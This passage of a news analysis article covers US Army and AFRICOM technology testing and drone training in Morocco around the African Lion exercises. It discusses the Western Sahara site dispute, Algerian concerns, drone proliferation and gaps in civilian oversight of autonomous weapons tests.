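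From 3 to 14 October, more than ten American companies tested driverless vehicles with counter-drone equipment at Tan-Tan. Developers checked whether the vehicles could cross rough ground by themselves and keep working under jamming, according to Italpress' *Marocco-Usa, a Tan-Tan test di veicoli senza conducente contro i droni*. Lt. Col. Corbett Baxter, AMTEC's deputy director for SETAF-AF, said the Army could test, evaluate, validate and buy in one place. This saves time but also makes it easier for an office that wants to buy a product to decide that the product has passed.

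The drone academy has also had a trial run. Chase (2026), in *Inaugural drone academics held in Morocco during African Lion 26*, reported that more than 20 service members from Ghana, Morocco, Nigeria and the United States graduated from two courses in Agadir on 5 May. Operators trained for ten days, ending with four days of flying, and had to pass tests on emergency procedures. Planners spent eight days learning to fit drones into larger operations, including how to keep them clear of other aircraft and use them in strikes. The academy's published curriculum repeats the main subjects of the planners' course almost word for word, so that course was effectively the trial run.

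In September AFRICOM, the Moroccan forces and the Utah National Guard held another course in Agadir, this time for instructors as well as operators, according to Le360's *Coopération militaire Maroc-États-Unis*. Instructors are more useful to Morocco in the long run because they can teach others after the Americans leave.

### Open ranges and fewer American troops

The Army chose Morocco for the reasons Dubaz gave before African Lion 26: varied terrain, uncrowded airspace and open radio frequencies. The open frequencies are especially useful for counter-drone tests. A jammer that stops a drone can also disrupt nearby phones, satellite navigation and aircraft radios, so testers can't easily use one near a city or a busy airport. Long-range missile tests need a lot of empty land or sea.

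In iAfrica's *African Lion 2026 to Debut AI and Advanced Warfare Systems in Morocco*, Nabil al-Andalusi, head of the Maghreb Centre for Strategic Studies, attributed the choice of Morocco to its political stability, disciplined forces and capable intelligence services.

AFRICOM has its own reason for wanting new technology. According to DefenseScoop, Gen. Anderson told lawmakers in May that the command's posture in Africa had shrunk by 75% in ten years and that it struggled with "an intelligence black hole". The second Trump administration is moving forces toward homeland defense and the Pacific, and wants African partners to handle more of their own security.

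AFRICOM hopes to partly offset its shrinking troop presence with cheap ground sensors, long-endurance aircraft, and commercial satellites. It is also considering autonomous aircraft to deliver medical supplies. Lt. Col. Jared Bindl, the command's first chief innovation officer, described these plans to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. Africa Command wants tech innovation to offset troops’ shrinking ground presence*. Sensors can replace some of the people who used to watch a road or a coast, but someone still has to reach the place after a warning. With fewer Americans nearby, that will usually be an African unit, which is a good reason to train partners as well as buy sensors.

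### What Morocco and American companies gain

Gen. Mohammed Berrid, who commands Morocco's Southern Zone, said AMTEC would give both countries' industries a partner for "joint innovation and export opportunities", according to ADF Magazine. Morocco is already Africa's largest buyer of American arms, with sales of more than $8.5 billion, and it also buys from Israel. Shortly before African Lion 26, it signed a ten-year defense roadmap with the United States that includes modernizing its forces, Acosta (2026) reported in *Maniobras militares de EEUU con drones e IA en Marruecos*.

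Morocco could gain more from making drones than from hosting tests of American ones. Bindl told Vincent that AFRICOM was planning small workshops with 3D printers and lathes, where partners could build and modify their own drones. Morocco, Ghana and Djibouti are the first candidates. The workshops are still only a proposal. Most of the companies in the published accounts of the tests are American.

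African Lion gives American companies a chance to sell abroad. Before the 2026 exercise, Hepburn wrote that dozens of countries would watch the vendors' demonstrations, which could lead to foreign military sales. On 13 October, Morocco and seven other countries signed statements of intent to join the Army's online marketplaces for drones and counter-drone systems, according to The Vanguard USA. The Army therefore has an interest in calling products "validated" even when it doesn't buy them, so foreign buyers have reason to ask how often a product failed.

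### African Lion 2027 and Dakhla

American planners want more than 45 countries to take part in the 2027 exercise. They plan to center it on another command field exercise and have companies help design the training, according to *African Lion devient aussi un banc d'essai pour l'industrie de défense américaine* (2026), an article on the news site Bladi.net.

*Les États-Unis préparent au Maroc des frappes à longue portée* (2026) lists three priorities Baxter set out in November: supplies and medical care in remote places, autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles and other platforms that keep soldiers out of danger, and cheap long-range strikes. The Army also wants AI tools to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons when communications are poor. It will try some of the technology first at Justified Accord, an exercise in East Africa in February and March.

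The Moroccan and American announcements differ on the start date and the places.

| | Royal Moroccan Armed Forces | US planners |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 April 2027 | 19 April 2027 |
| End | 7 May | 7 May |
| Places in Morocco or under its control | Agadir, Tan-Tan, Guelmim, Benguerir, Kenitra, Dakhla | Agadir and Cap Draa, with other places still open |

Both dates may be right. In 2026 the exercise officially started a week before Morocco's opening ceremony, and the American dates for 2027 also cover Ghana, Senegal and Tunisia.

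The difference over Dakhla is more important. The Moroccan list, which Le360 reported in September, includes Dakhla, which is in Western Sahara. Morocco claims and mostly controls this former Spanish colony, while the Polisario Front, supported by Algeria, wants independence for it. The American plans in The North Africa Post's *Morocco & U.S. Armies Start Planning for African Lion 2027* (2026) don't mention Dakhla, but they don't rule it out, because the planners were still identifying possible locations. Until the United States confirms it, Dakhla is best regarded as a Moroccan proposal.

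Acosta noted that the Moroccan sites for 2026 avoided the controversy over Western Sahara that had affected earlier editions. The United States has recognized Morocco's claim to the territory since December 2020, so an event in Dakhla would fit US policy, but it would be more awkward for participating countries that don't recognize the claim.

### Algeria, the spread of drones and civilian oversight

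Algeria is concerned about the closer military ties between Morocco and the United States, according to Africtelegraph. It broke off diplomatic relations with Morocco in 2021 and has signed several large arms contracts with Russia. Tan-Tan is roughly 240 kilometers from the Algerian border, which is within range of the Long Range Precision Munition that the Army fired during African Lion 26. There is no sign that the United States plans to station such weapons there or sell them to Morocco. Algeria could still respond by buying more weapons, and Morocco might then want more too.

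Spain has a smaller stake. Africtelegraph reports that Spain is also following the changes, and El Español emphasized that the test site is about 200 kilometers from the Canary Islands.

Training and workshops could also spread armed drones in a region with many coups and insurgencies. If the United States stops trusting a government, it can stop supplying missiles, but the pilots it trained will keep their skills and a workshop can keep making drones from commercial parts. Older kinds of training have had a similar problem. Assimi Goïta, who led Mali's 2020 coup, had trained with American forces. However, armed groups already use drones, and refusing to train their opponents wouldn't change that. Teaching defense against drones first would be less risky than teaching strikes, although the academy plans to cover strikes.

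Civilian oversight has had less public attention. One student on the September course, a sergeant in Utah's Air National Guard, suggested to Le360 that drones could help police control crowds by following people involved in violence. That could be lawful and useful, but it would need rules on whom the police may follow and how long they may keep the video. The same questions would arise if graduates from Morocco, Ghana or Nigeria later helped their own police.

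AMTEC is based on an agreement between two military commands, and their public descriptions don't mention a civilian body that reviews what companies test there. American weapons that select their own targets still need a senior review under Directive 3000.09 unless an exemption applies. However, the directive covers weapons that the Pentagon develops or fields, and a company can now apply to use the range without a Pentagon contract. It is unclear who would have to approve the test if such a company brought a weapon that selects its own targets.
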